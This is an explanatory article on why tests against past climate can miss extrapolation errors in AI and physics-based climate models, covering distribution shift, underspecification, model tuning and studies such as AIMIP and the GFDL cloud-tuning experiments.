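# Why tests on past climate can miss extrapolation errors in models used for climate projections

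## How models for climate projection are built and tested

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models of the atmosphere and found that most reproduced the climate since 1979 with smaller errors than an established physics-based model. The same models then simulated the climate with the ocean surface 2 or 4 °C warmer everywhere. In physics-based models, this makes the land warm more than the sea, but in three of the eight AI models the land cooled.

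Researchers judge a climate model mostly by how well it reproduces the observed climate, even when they want to use it to project the climate of 2050 or 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario, which is an assumed future course of greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine airborne particles) and land use. Unlike a forecast, a projection is conditional on its scenario, which the world may or may not follow.

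A forcing is an outside influence that changes the climate, such as greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic eruptions or slow changes in the Earth's orbit. Scientists express its strength in watts per square metre (W/m²), as the change it causes in the balance between the energy the Earth takes in and the energy it gives off. Some scenarios are named after this number. In RCP2.6, forcing peaks at about 3 W/m² and falls to 2.6 by 2100, while in RCP8.5 it passes 8.5.

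The climate also fluctuates when forcing is constant. These fluctuations, which last from days to decades, are called internal variability. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. A free-running simulation uses the real world's forcing but does not reproduce its sequence of weather, so its El Niños occur in different years from the real ones. This mismatch is not a model error, but it means that researchers can compare such a simulation with observations only through averages and other statistics over many years, not date by date.

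### From emissions to local impacts

Getting from an emission scenario to a design choice, such as the height of a flood wall, takes several models, starting with a global climate model. This model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells, typically 25 to 300 km across, and steps the equations of fluid motion forward in time. Those equations come from physics rather than from a fit to climate data. But a cumulus cloud is far smaller than a cell, so the model needs a formula, called a parameterisation, that gives the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from average conditions there, such as humidity and temperature. The formula usually contains numbers that modellers have to choose because neither theory nor observation determines them well.

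*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how modelling centres make that choice, which they call tuning. One of the numbers scales the speed at which ice crystals fall. Faster crystals leave less ice cloud, so the simulated Earth absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Modellers adjust the speed to bring both flows near their observed values. Small adjustments can have a large effect on temperature, because a change of 1 W/m² in the global energy balance typically moves the simulated global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 K. By comparison, clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m² on balance, with an uncertainty of several W/m². Of the 23 centres that answered a survey in 2014, 22 reported adjusting parameters to get properties such as the global energy balance right. These models can therefore fairly be called physics-based, but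 they are also partly fitted to the observed climate.

AI models of the atmosphere take the place of the global model's atmosphere and get most or all of their behaviour from data. The data are usually a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A reanalysis has a value for every cell and every hour, which is what makes it convenient for training, though observations constrain some of those values (rainfall, for instance) only loosely. Many of the AI models work by repeated steps, which Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write in this form:

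x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, Δt is a step of perhaps six hours, and f is a neural network. Training adjusts the network until its steps match the reanalysis over a few hours or days. To simulate a climate, modelers apply the network thousands of times in a row and compute statistics of the output. Training thus optimizes short forecasts, but Beucler and colleagues note that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a smaller climate error or a better response to forcing.

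Machine-learning models differ in how much physics they include. Hybrid models such as Google's NeuralGCM keep the equations of motion and fit only the processes too small for the grid. Some others include a few conservation laws, for air mass or moisture, and fit everything else.

An emulator is a fast statistical or AI model trained to reproduce the output of a physics-based model. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) also applies the word to models trained on observations or reanalysis. A physics-based model can simulate a world with four times today's carbon dioxide, and an emulator can train on that simulation, whereas a reanalysis stops at the present. But an emulator trained on a physics-based model also learns that model's errors.

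Global models commonly resolve detail of 100 to 200 km, but a planner may need detail of 1 to 10 km. Downscaling derives the local detail from the coarse output. Dynamical downscaling uses a regional physics-based model built much like the global one. Statistical downscaling needs far less computation because it uses a fitted relationship and leaves all the physics to the global model that supplies its input. *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate* (Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues, 2018) divides statistical downscaling into two steps. The training step uses model output and local observations from the same past period to derive a rule that turns the first into the second. The application step applies that rule to model output for the future.

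Bias correction, which often forms part of downscaling, adjusts simulated values so that their statistics match observations over a calibration period. In its simplest form:

corrected value = simulated value − (simulated past average − observed past average)

If a model is 2 K too cold in a valley between 1979 and 2008, a simple bias correction adds 2 K to every temperature there, including those for 2090. This assumes that the error stays the same. The correction doesn't change the climate-change signal (the future average minus the past average), because it adds the same amount to both averages. More elaborate methods correct cold, ordinary and hot days by different amounts, which can change the signal.

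The last group is impact models, which estimate how climate affects rivers, species and economies. Streamflow models calculate a river's flow from rainfall and temperature. Traditional ones conserve water as they track it through stores of snow, soil moisture and groundwater, and hydrologists calibrate the rates at which those stores fill and drain against river gauges. Newer ones use a neural network for the whole relation between weather and flow. Physics places almost no constraints on models of species and economies. Species distribution models relate the places where biologists have recorded a species to the climate of those places. Economic damage models often fit a curve relating past income or growth to past temperature, then extend it to warmer years.

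### The standard tests

Modellers speak of a model's skill, meaning how closely its output matches a reference by some stated score. The plainest score is bias, the model's average minus the reference's average at one place. To get a single number for the globe, one combines the biases bᵢ of all the cells:

root-mean-square bias = √(Σ wᵢ bᵢ²)

where wᵢ is the share of the Earth's surface that cell i covers. The squaring keeps opposite errors from cancelling. A model that is 2 K too warm over half the planet and 2 K too cold over the other half has an average bias of zero and a root-mean-square bias of 2 K. The score was designed to show whether a model puts the right average climate in the right places, and it does that well.

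Root-mean-square error is calculated the same way, but from individual values, such as daily temperatures, instead of long averages. It makes sense only when the model and the reference share the same weather, as when a hydrologist runs a streamflow model with observed rainfall and compares its flows with gauge measurements.

Both scores make a model look better than it is if they are computed on the data used to fit it, since a model with enough adjustable numbers can match chance patterns in that data along with real ones. The hold-out test was designed to detect this overfitting by fitting the model on one part of the data and scoring it on another. The AI atmosphere comparison, for example, had participants train their models on data from 1979 to 2014 and kept 2015 to 2024 for testing.

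A single hold-out test wastes data, and its result may depend on which years were held back. Cross-validation repeats the test so that every part of the data is used for testing. In k-fold cross-validation, one splits the data into k parts, fits the model to all but one, scores it on the part left out, repeats this for each part and averages the scores. *Downscaled Climate Projections*, a set of local projections, gives a typical example. Its developers divided station observations and reanalysis for the 60 years from 1950 to 2009 into twenty three-year blocks. For each block, they fitted their statistical model to the other 57 years and tested it on the three left out. They used the results both to evaluate the model and to decide how many predictors the final version should contain.

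*Pitfalls of cross validation* (Tippett, 2010) states that the purpose of cross-validation is to estimate how a model performs on independent data. This requires leaving out enough data for the omitted part to be independent of the rest. Neighbouring days have similar weather, so a model fitted to Monday and Wednesday can estimate Tuesday's weather well.

A model can pass all of these tests by getting a state of the climate right. Trend comparison tests change by fitting one straight line to the model's yearly averages and another to the reference's, then comparing the slopes. It is the standard test closest to what a projection requires, and it can reveal problems that average errors hide. For example, the three AI models that cooled the land under a warmer ocean had also shown less warming than was observed from 2015 to 2024.

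One weakness of testing a model against observed warming is that internal variability also affects how much warming occurs, strongly over a decade and noticeably even over a century. Hourdin and colleagues put the effect at about 0.1 K either way on a century's warming, for runs of one model that differ only in their starting state. The observed warming of about 1 K also reflects a single instance of this variability, so the test can't distinguish between models that come within 0.1 K of it.

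The other weakness is that developers of physics-based models already know the warming record their models are tested against. In the 2014 survey, 35 per cent of modellers rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their model, and 30 per cent said they would not consider it at all. In the first group's models, a good match to the record is partly built in. The record may also have influenced the second group's models, because models develop over many years of earlier versions and discarded options.

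### Why every test is a substitute

A weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow and collects hundreds of such results in a year, but a projection of the climate of the 2080s can be checked only once, in the 2080s. By then, dams designed using the projection will have been built and the emissions released. Even then, researchers would have to rerun the old model with the forcing that actually occurred, because the world will not have followed any of today's scenarios exactly. Internal variability would still blur the comparison.

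Beucler and colleagues point out that the historical record contains only one case of the slow response to forcing, in which the various forcings changed together. They add that neither AI models nor physics-based models can be verified against a climate that nobody has observed. For statistical downscaling, Lanzante and colleagues conclude that only future observations could strictly test the method. They regard cross-validation as useful but no replacement, because the held-out years differ far less from the training years than the late twenty-first century will. Every test available today therefore uses a substitute for the future climate, and has to be judged by how well the substitute represents that climate.

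The training distribution is the range and combinations of conditions in the data used to fit a model. Prediction inside this distribution is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. A summer day may fall outside the distribution even if the record contains its temperature and its soil dryness, but never the two together.

Stationarity is the assumption that a relationship found in past data still holds in a changed climate. *Statistical Downscaling*, a page from the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), describes it as underlying every statistical downscaling technique. Suppose a station in a valley has always been 3 K warmer on July afternoons than the grid cell around it. If that gap depends on moist soil in the hills, and the hills dry out, the gap will no longer be 3 K, perhaps even on days with ordinary temperatures. So a relationship can fail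 even when the variables that the model uses stay within their past range. Some relationships, such as the equations of motion, also hold far outside that range.

Some aspects of a warmer future lie within the training distribution. Beucler and colleagues give the example of snow, whose depth and reflectivity already vary enormously with latitude and elevation. They think it plausible that today's range covers the conditions snow will meet in a warmer world. If so, a snow model fitted to present observations from many places would mostly interpolate, while one fitted at a single mountain station might have to extrapolate.

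## Why errors on the past do not limit errors in a warmer future

A small error on past data limits the error in a warmer climate only while the future stays close enough to the past, and strong warming takes the climate too far from it. A test score averages a model's error over the conditions in the test, and some conditions of the late twenty-first century lie outside them. Many functions that give nearly the same results inside the tested range diverge beyond it, so we can't tell from the score which of them will still be right.

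### What the score averages over

Let x stand for a model's inputs, such as temperature and soil moisture, and y for the outcome it should predict. A penalty ℓ, usually the squared error, measures how wrong the prediction f(x) is. Call the distribution of inputs and outcomes in the historical climate P, and the one in the future climate Q. The model then has two expected errors:

R_P(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over P

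R_Q(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over Q

A hold-out test estimates R_P, the model's expected error in the past climate, but the quality of a projection depends on R_Q, its expected error in the warmer future climate. Testing on more years from the past climate makes the estimate of R_P more precise but adds no information about R_Q.

There is a link between the two, but it needs assumptions. If the relationship between x and y stays the same, and no input becomes more than k times as common as it was, then

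R_Q(f) ≤ k · R_P(f)

because each possible mistake counts at most k times as heavily as before. Take a model with a past mean squared error of 4 K², which is a root-mean-square error of 2 K, and let some kinds of day become 30 times as common. The future mean squared error could then reach 120 K², or about 11 K after taking the root. That is the worst case, in which the model makes all its mistakes on exactly those days and the future contains little else. For an input that never occurred in the past there is no finite k, and the past error sets no limit at all.

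A weather model's average score can hide large errors on record-breaking events, because records are too rare to affect the average much. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared AI weather models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, a physics-based forecast. According to heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models*, the AI models did well across all weather situations combined but underestimated record heat, cold and wind. The further a record exceeded earlier extremes, the more they underestimated it.

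An average over days can also hide a wrong response to warming. Suppose a model predicts daily temperature with a typical error of 2 K, has no average error in the period used to fit it, and captures only 70 per cent of any later warming. If the test period is 0.5 K warmer, the model comes out 0.15 K too cold on average. Squared errors from unrelated causes add, so its root-mean-square error is

√(2² + 0.15²) = 2.006 K

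instead of 2.000 K. In a ten-year test, chance alone would move the score by about 0.02 K, several times as much as the flaw does. At 4 K of warming the same model misses 1.2 K. Even then its daily error would be only 2.33 K, which many users would accept, although the projection would be wrong by nearly a third of the warming.

The flaw is much easier to see when comparing averages than when comparing individual days, because daily errors largely cancel in an average. If the daily error is 2 K and each day's error is independent, the mean over 3,650 days has an uncertainty of 0.03 K. If errors persist, so that only one day in five counts as independent, the uncertainty is about 0.07 K. A shortfall of 0.15 K is at least twice either value. Comparing trends has the same advantage.

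This works best when the model receives the observed weather. With a free-running simulation, internal variability in the model and in the record can easily produce a difference of 0.15 K even if the model is perfect. Running the model many times averages out only the model's variability. If the record contained 1 K of warming, the shortfall would be 0.3 K, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Short records therefore weaken the tests that are best at revealing a wrong response.

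### New inputs and changed relationships

The climate has already changed measurably since satellites began to observe it. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divided the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2025 into five periods and compared each later period with the first, using global monthly averages of temperature, precipitation, water vapour and the height of a mid-level pressure surface. The statistical evidence that the distributions differed grew stronger with each successive period. The world warmed by less than 1 K over that time, so 4 K of warming would take the climate much further from its state in the 1980s.

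A model can go wrong in a warmer future for two reasons. The simpler one is that its inputs leave the known range. A streamflow model may be given a storm heavier than any in its record, or an atmosphere model a column of air warmer and moister than any in its data. The true relationship may not have changed, but the model has no data on that part of it.

In the other case, the inputs look ordinary but stationarity fails, as it did for the valley station when the hills around it dried out. Suppose the outcome depends on the recorded inputs x and an omitted factor z, so that y = h(x, z). A model fitted to x alone learns the average of h(x, z) over the values of z that occurred with x in the past. If z later changes, the average outcome for a given x changes too, even though the underlying law h stays the same. For example, a model of plant growth might use temperature, light and soil moisture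 but leave out carbon dioxide. On a mild, moist day in 2090, all its inputs may resemble past values, so a check for unusual inputs would not detect a problem, but the plants will take up a different amount of carbon because the air contains more carbon dioxide.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to separate these causes exactly. Let r_P(x) be the model's average error at input x under the old relationship and r_Q(x) its average error there under the new one. Let S be a distribution over inputs that are common in both settings. Then

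R_Q − R_P = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

where E_S is an average over S, and likewise for P and Q. The first bracket is the extra error from a larger share of familiar but difficult inputs. The middle term compares the two relationships at the same inputs, so it isolates a changed relationship. The last bracket is the error from inputs that were rare or absent before. Cai and colleagues developed the method for cases such as a model that predicted employment with 70 per cent accuracy in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61 per cent in Maryland. Someone could survey Maryland and compute all three terms. For the climate of 2090, a simulation can supply plausible inputs, but nobody has the observed outcomes that the last two terms require.

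Researchers can, however, measure both problems within today's climate. In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) used hourly measurements from 207 towers that record the exchange of carbon and water between land and air. They tested models on later years at the same towers, on 40 randomly chosen towers withheld from training, and on the 40 warmest towers. To measure how far the inputs had shifted, they trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, which it can do well only if the two differ. To measure how far the relationship had changed, they reweighted the test data to match the training inputs and checked how much error remained beyond the usual level.

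The inputs shifted least for later years and most for the warmest towers. But the relationship between the inputs and evapotranspiration, the water that plants and soil give off, changed markedly both for the warmest towers and for later years at familiar towers. It changed less for the randomly chosen towers. Fries and colleagues point to drivers missing from the models' inputs, such as soil properties and the plants growing under the trees. A test on later years can therefore involve a changed relationship, even though its inputs shift the least.

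### Functions that agree on the past

New inputs would do little harm if the past data allowed only one continuation. Usually they allow many. Let x now be global warming since the start of a record, and consider two candidate rules for the warming at one station:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3 tanh(x/3)

Tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off, so g never exceeds 3 K. A third candidate is a regression tree, a common machine-learning model that divides the inputs into ranges and predicts the average of the training values in each range. Suppose its training data end at 0.5 K.

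| Global warming | f | g | Regression tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 K | 0.500 K | 0.495 K | just under 0.5 K |
| 2 K | 2.00 K | 1.75 K | just under 0.5 K |
| 4 K | 4.00 K | 2.61 K | just under 0.5 K |

For inputs up to 0.5 K, f and g differ by less than 0.005 K, but at 4 K they differ by 1.4 K. Even if the yearly values at the station scattered by only 0.1 K, telling the two functions apart would take on the order of ten thousand independent years of data in the tested range. Comparing trends doesn't help, since both functions rise at practically the same rate over the first 0.5 K. A trend test can detect a response that is wrong from the beginning, like that of the model that captures 70 per cent of the warming, but not one that goes wrong later. The tree's prediction stays flat above 0.5 K because every input there falls into its last range.

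The flat line is also a problem for random forests, which are widely used. A random forest averages the predictions of many regression trees, so its predictions also stay close to values in its training data. In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) trained one to replace the formula for convection (the rising of warm, moist air) in a simplified global atmosphere without land or seasons. The forest reproduced 95 per cent of the variance in precipitation on unseen data from its training climate, which had an average surface temperature of 288 K. When they used it to simulate a climate of 295 K, it failed to capture the change between the two climates.

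Neural networks extrapolate differently depending on how they are built. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, so the network's output is made up of flat pieces joined at creases. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that, under idealised training conditions, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In their experiments, the predictions of deeper networks also became almost perfectly straight close to the edge of the training data. Such a network extrapolates well if the true relationship is straight and the training data cover all directions, but badly if the relationship curves. Networks built from tanh units extrapolated a tanh function well, given a wide enough training range, but not other functions.

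More training data inside the range doesn't prevent errors outside it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted small ReLU networks to the curve x² with 5 to 150 points. With more points, the error inside the range fell about eightfold, mostly because the networks better placed their creases, the points where their slope changes. But beyond the last crease, a ReLU network can only continue in a straight line. The paper cautions that the theorem covers only ReLU. For GELU, a smoother unit, it reports divergence on both sides of the data, although the shape of a single unit suggests that one side would level off.

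D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation in machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting state.

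The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 1.2 with one infectious day. But at the peak, 30 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. They found pairs of settings that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, even though they had generated the data from the same equations they were fitting.

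Another test compared 1,000 versions of a genetic score for eye pressure, which differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable gene variants they used. All performed about equally well on British participants. The rank correlation between performance on British and non-British participants was only 0.135, so choosing the version that did best on British participants would have been close to choosing at random for non-British participants.

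D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a feature that helps models fit the training data stops being useful later. Every well-trained model then has the same defect, whereas underspecified models differ from one another. Agreement among retrained versions of a model therefore doesn't show that the model is reliable, because they may share a structural failure. For example, fifty regression trees fitted to the station record above would agree with one another at 4 K but miss most of the warming.

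One test on the tower measurements resembles the use of models in climate projections. Fries and colleagues compared models of evapotranspiration, including a plain neural network and one trained with Group DRO, a method that aims to reduce the error in the worst-predicted group of training data. They reported the error that one test tower in ten exceeded. For weekly averages at randomly chosen towers, this was 4.0 for the plain network and 4.1 for Group DRO, in the benchmark's scaled units. At the warmest towers, it was 4.0 for the plain network and 7.3 for Group DRO, a large difference that could not be seen in the results from randomly chosen towers.

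### A controlled experiment with plant growth

Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*, set up an experiment in which they knew the true relationship. They simulated gross primary production (GPP), the carbon that plants take up through photosynthesis, with this equation:

GPP = ε_max(CO₂) · PAR · fPAR · f_Tmin · f_VPD · f_SM + ε

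PAR is the sunlight that plants can use, and fPAR is the share of it that their leaves absorb. The next three factors represent stress from low temperature, dry air and dry soil. ε_max is the efficiency with which plants use light to fix carbon, and it depends on carbon dioxide. ε is random noise. The stress factors and fPAR level off in extreme conditions, but PAR and ε_max do not. For example, the soil factor levels off when soil is already so wet that more water makes no difference.

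The inputs came from simulations of the historical and future climate by a comprehensive Earth system model. The training data covered the period since 1850 at sites in similar climate zones and included wind speed, which the equation does not use. Each of the four researchers then built a model without knowing which input was which. They produced a linear model, a plain neural network, an attention-based network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one time step to the next.

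They scored the models with the normalised Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NNSE = 1 / (1 + mean squared error / variance of the true values)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.5. In cross-validation all four scored above 0.9, so their squared error was less than about a ninth of the variance. At sites on other continents they scored above 0.7. In the changed climate, three of the four scored below 0.6, which Reimers and colleagues describe as virtually no skill.

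All three tests used the same equation for plant growth, so a change in that equation cannot explain the drop. Most of the networks responded to their inputs about as strongly as the true equation does where its response does not level off, which suggests that the drop occurred because they had not learned the levelling off. The LSTM extrapolated best because its output has a built-in maximum, so it has to level off somewhere even if it did not learn to do so from the data.

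That ceiling happened to suit this problem, but a ceiling can do harm when predicting floods. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) found that an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss river catchments could not predict flows above a theoretical limit. This limit was well below the highest flows in the training data.

The plant experiment is small, with one model of each type and a single equation. Reimers and colleagues published it as a conference abstract that gives thresholds instead of exact scores. Their group's publication list, on the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *Adapting Machine Learning for Earth Systems* page, contains no full paper on it. The experiment is still unusually direct evidence, because the researchers ran the same models through all three tests and knew the right answer in each.

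### What today's climate already contains

One objection is that much of the future climate will resemble conditions that models can already be tested on. Stockholm's summers in 2090 may resemble those Paris has now, and a warm season today resembles a cool one in a warmer world. Researchers use the term "space-for-time reasoning" for treating places as stand-ins for later times.

O'Gorman and Dwyer found partial support for this objection. When they trained their random forest only on the warm climate, it worked in both climates, because the middle latitudes of the warm climate were similar enough to the tropics of the cooler one to serve as training examples. The forest failed when they trained it only on the cooler climate, where nothing resembled the tropics of the warm one. The objection therefore holds for places that are cool today but not for the hottest places, which have no warmer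 counterpart today to train on.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues similarly trained up to 200 neural networks on the cooler season to predict monthly precipitation, then scored them on the warmer season. They also trained the same designs on 1979 to 1988 and scored them on 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, designs that performed better under the change of season also performed better in the later climate. The relationship became unreliable where the climate had shifted too little to separate the designs, because their ranking was then mostly sampling noise. The result is encouraging, but the climate changed by less than 1 K between the two periods, and it is unknown whether the relationship holds at 4 K.

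A model also has to apply what it learns from one place correctly in another. Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*, report that current AI and hybrid models gave poor and unphysical results in their tests. They conclude that the models have probably learned statistical relationships tied to particular locations. Such a model may have been trained on thousands of examples of Paris weather and still be unable to apply them to Stockholm.

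Omitted factors limit tests in new places more severely. Carbon dioxide, for example, is almost evenly mixed through the atmosphere, so nowhere on Earth today, however warm, has the concentration of 2090. In the plant experiment, performance dropped between the test on other continents and the test in the changed climate, as one would expect if new places reproduce only some of the future's new conditions.

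### What physics rules out

Physical constraints rule out some functions that fit the data, such as those that create energy from nothing or produce negative rainfall, but a great many wrong functions still satisfy them. O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest conserved energy exactly and never produced negative precipitation in any climate, yet it still got the warming wrong.

Physics helps more when it identifies quantities that keep the same meaning as the climate warms. Saturated air holds about 7 per cent more water vapour per degree of warming, so the amount of vapour soon leaves its past range, while relative humidity stays between zero and about 100 per cent. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) applied this idea to a neural network that represents processes too small for a global model's grid. With the original inputs, the network's mean squared error rose about tenfold in the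 tropics of a warmer climate. Rescaling three inputs (humidity, temperature and the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface) using physical relationships brought the error within about 25 per cent of that of a network trained on the warm climate. The rescaling moves future inputs back into the range of the training data, so the network can interpolate. It can't account for factors missing from the inputs.

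A model can also take its entire functional form from physics. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared neural networks with a physical formula for the radiation reaching the surface, which had only 38 adjustable numbers. The formula lost much less accuracy than the networks when the season changed. But it was clearly less accurate than all of them in the training season, so someone choosing by the ordinary hold-out score would have rejected the more robust model. A network that kept the formula's division into clear and cloudy skies, and gave each part only the inputs that matter there, fell between the formula and the other networks, both in its accuracy in the training season and in how much accuracy it lost when the season changed.

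Radiation is a favourable case because its laws are well known. Physics constrains clouds and convection less tightly, and even physics-based climate models rely on tuned formulas for them.

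## Models that fit the record equally well but project different futures

Modellers have so much freedom in tuning how clouds and convection are represented that two physics-based models can match the observed climate about equally well and still project very different amounts of warming. Physics hardly constrains economic damage models, and those that fit past data equally well can disagree even on whether warming will raise or lower income.

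Two models are indistinguishable on a record when no agreed score separates them by more than sampling noise. To check this for one score, take each case in the test, such as one country in one year, and subtract model B's penalty from model A's:

dᵢ = ℓ(A's prediction, yᵢ) − ℓ(B's prediction, yᵢ)

If the average difference between the two models' scores is within about two standard errors of zero, there is no good reason to prefer either model on that score. Researchers have to agree on the scores beforehand, because anyone who tries enough of them will find one that separates the models by chance. A longer record or a new kind of measurement may still distinguish the models later.

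Two models can get the same score on every test and both be poor, for example if both place the monsoon 500 km too far south. Disagreement between models is easier to deal with when one is better than the other. If only one misplaces the monsoon, anyone who needs monsoon projections can discard that model.

### Errors that cancel in the present climate

Modellers tune to totals, and a total can be right because errors in its parts cancel. Suppose clouds cover 50 per cent of the Earth in one model and reflect 100 W/m² of sunlight where they occur, while in another they cover 40 per cent and reflect 125 W/m². Both models reflect an average of 50 W/m², so a test of the total can't distinguish them. But if each degree of warming removes one percentage point of cloud cover, the first model's Earth absorbs an extra 1 W/m² per degree and the second's an extra 1.25 W/m².

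Zhao, Golaz and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty in Model Climate Sensitivity Traced to Representations of Cumulus Precipitation Microphysics*, showed how much a single formula can affect a model's climate sensitivity. They built three versions of an atmosphere model at GFDL that differed only in how rising convective clouds turn condensed water into rain. In version H, all condensed water above a threshold amount falls as rain. Versions M and L mainly remove a fraction of the water as rain, with different settings. Both approaches are common in climate models.

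They tuned each version separately by adjusting only the numbers in its rain formula, then compared the results with observations for seven quantities, including rainfall, air temperature over land and the effect of clouds on radiation. For most of these quantities, the three versions did at least as well as most of a set of 22 CMIP5 models. (CMIP is the international project in which modelling centres run the same experiments; CMIP5 and CMIP6 are its fifth and sixth phases.) Then they raised the sea surface temperature by 2 K everywhere.

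| | H | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling by clouds today (W/m²) | 24.2 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| Global precipitation today (mm per day) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| Change in the clouds' effect per degree of warming (W/m²) | +0.57 | −0.1 | −0.38 |
| Sensitivity parameter (K per W/m²) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The sensitivity parameter is the warming it takes for the simulated Earth to lose one more W/m² to space. After 2 K of warming, H loses about 2.4 W/m² more than before and L about 4.2. A planet that loses less extra heat per degree has to warm more to balance the same forcing. The parameter differs from equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming a model gives for doubled carbon dioxide, because the experiment prescribes the ocean temperature and leaves out feedbacks such as melting sea ice. But earlier comparisons found that such experiments capture most of the differences between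 models in how clouds respond.

A simplified version of the two rules shows where the difference comes from. Let q be the water that condenses in a rising cloud, q₀ the threshold and k the fraction that rains out:

water left under the threshold rule = q₀ (if q is larger than q₀)

water left under the fractional rule = (1 − k) · q

With q = 3 grams per kilogram of air, q₀ = 1.5 and k = 0.5, both rules leave 1.5 grams. More water condenses in a warmer climate, and if q rises to 3.3, the threshold rule still leaves 1.5 grams but the fractional rule leaves 1.65. The leftover water passes into the surrounding air and sustains clouds there. Warming also reduces the amount of air that rises in convection, so under the threshold rule the total supply of cloud water shrinks, and low and middle clouds thin and let in more sunlight. Under the fractional rule, the extra water in each kilogram of air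 offsets some or all of the loss.

Zhao and colleagues found no observation that clearly favours one version. A threshold more closely resembles what happens in a single cloud, but the formula has to represent a whole population of clouds, and at that scale it is hard to argue that either rule is more realistic. L matched the present climate slightly less well than the other two, though the team suspected that tuning other parts of the model would reduce the gap. They did not test the differences against sampling noise, so the three versions can only be called nearly indistinguishable. They concluded that modellers can "engineer climate sensitivity" through their choice of rain formula.

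### When the warming record helps

In another GFDL experiment, simulated twentieth-century warming did distinguish the models. In *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) made two variants of the laboratory's climate model CM3, called CM3w and CM3c, by changing uncertain numbers in its cloud formulas. All three models had a realistic balance of radiation and nearly indistinguishable climates for 1981 to 2000. But over the twentieth century, CM3 warmed by 0.22 °C, CM3w by 0.57 °C and CM3c by practically nothing, compared with observed warming of 0.53 to 0.59 °C.

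Aerosols make clouds more reflective and longer-lasting, which offsets part of the warming from greenhouse gases. The variants differed by up to 1.2 W/m² in the size of this effect. Each result is an average over five runs, and the gaps are several times larger than the roughly 0.1 K by which internal variability raises or lowers a century's warming. Comparing trends therefore favours CM3w, although comparing average climates does not.

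But a model can also get the trend right through errors that cancel. To a rough approximation,

warming = s · (G − A)

where s is the warming per W/m² of forcing, G the forcing from greenhouse gases and A the cooling effect of aerosols. Suppose G has reached 2.8 W/m². A model with s = 0.4 and A = 0.8 warms by 0.8 K, and so does one with s = 0.8 and A = 1.8. If G later rises to 6 while cleaner air reduces A to 0.3 in both models, the first warms by 2.3 K and the second by 4.6 K. The record of global warming alone can't separate these two, because it only constrains the product. Zhao and colleagues accordingly recommend building models that differ deliberately in both sensitivity and aerosol effects, to find out which observations of the past century could tell them apart.

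### A range from 1.9 to 11.5 K

*Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response* (Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, 2005) explored many more combinations of settings. Through the project climateprediction.net, volunteers ran a Met Office climate model with a simplified ocean on their idle home computers. The team varied six settings that govern clouds and precipitation, including how fast ice falls and how quickly rising clouds mix with the air around them, using only values that specialists had judged plausible. Each run covered 15 years to calibrate the ocean, 15 years of the present climate and 15 years with doubled carbon dioxide, from which the team extrapolated the eventual warming.

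The team started with 2,578 runs, discarded unstable ones and averaged those with the same settings, which left 414 versions of the model. They then excluded six of these because of a known fault in the simplified ocean. The equilibrium climate sensitivities of the rest ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 K. Most were near 3.4 K, the value for the standard settings, but 4.2 per cent exceeded 8 K. The team also scored how well each version simulated the present climate, using temperature, air pressure, precipitation and two heat flows between sea and air. Every version's combined error was within or below the range of errors for other leading models.

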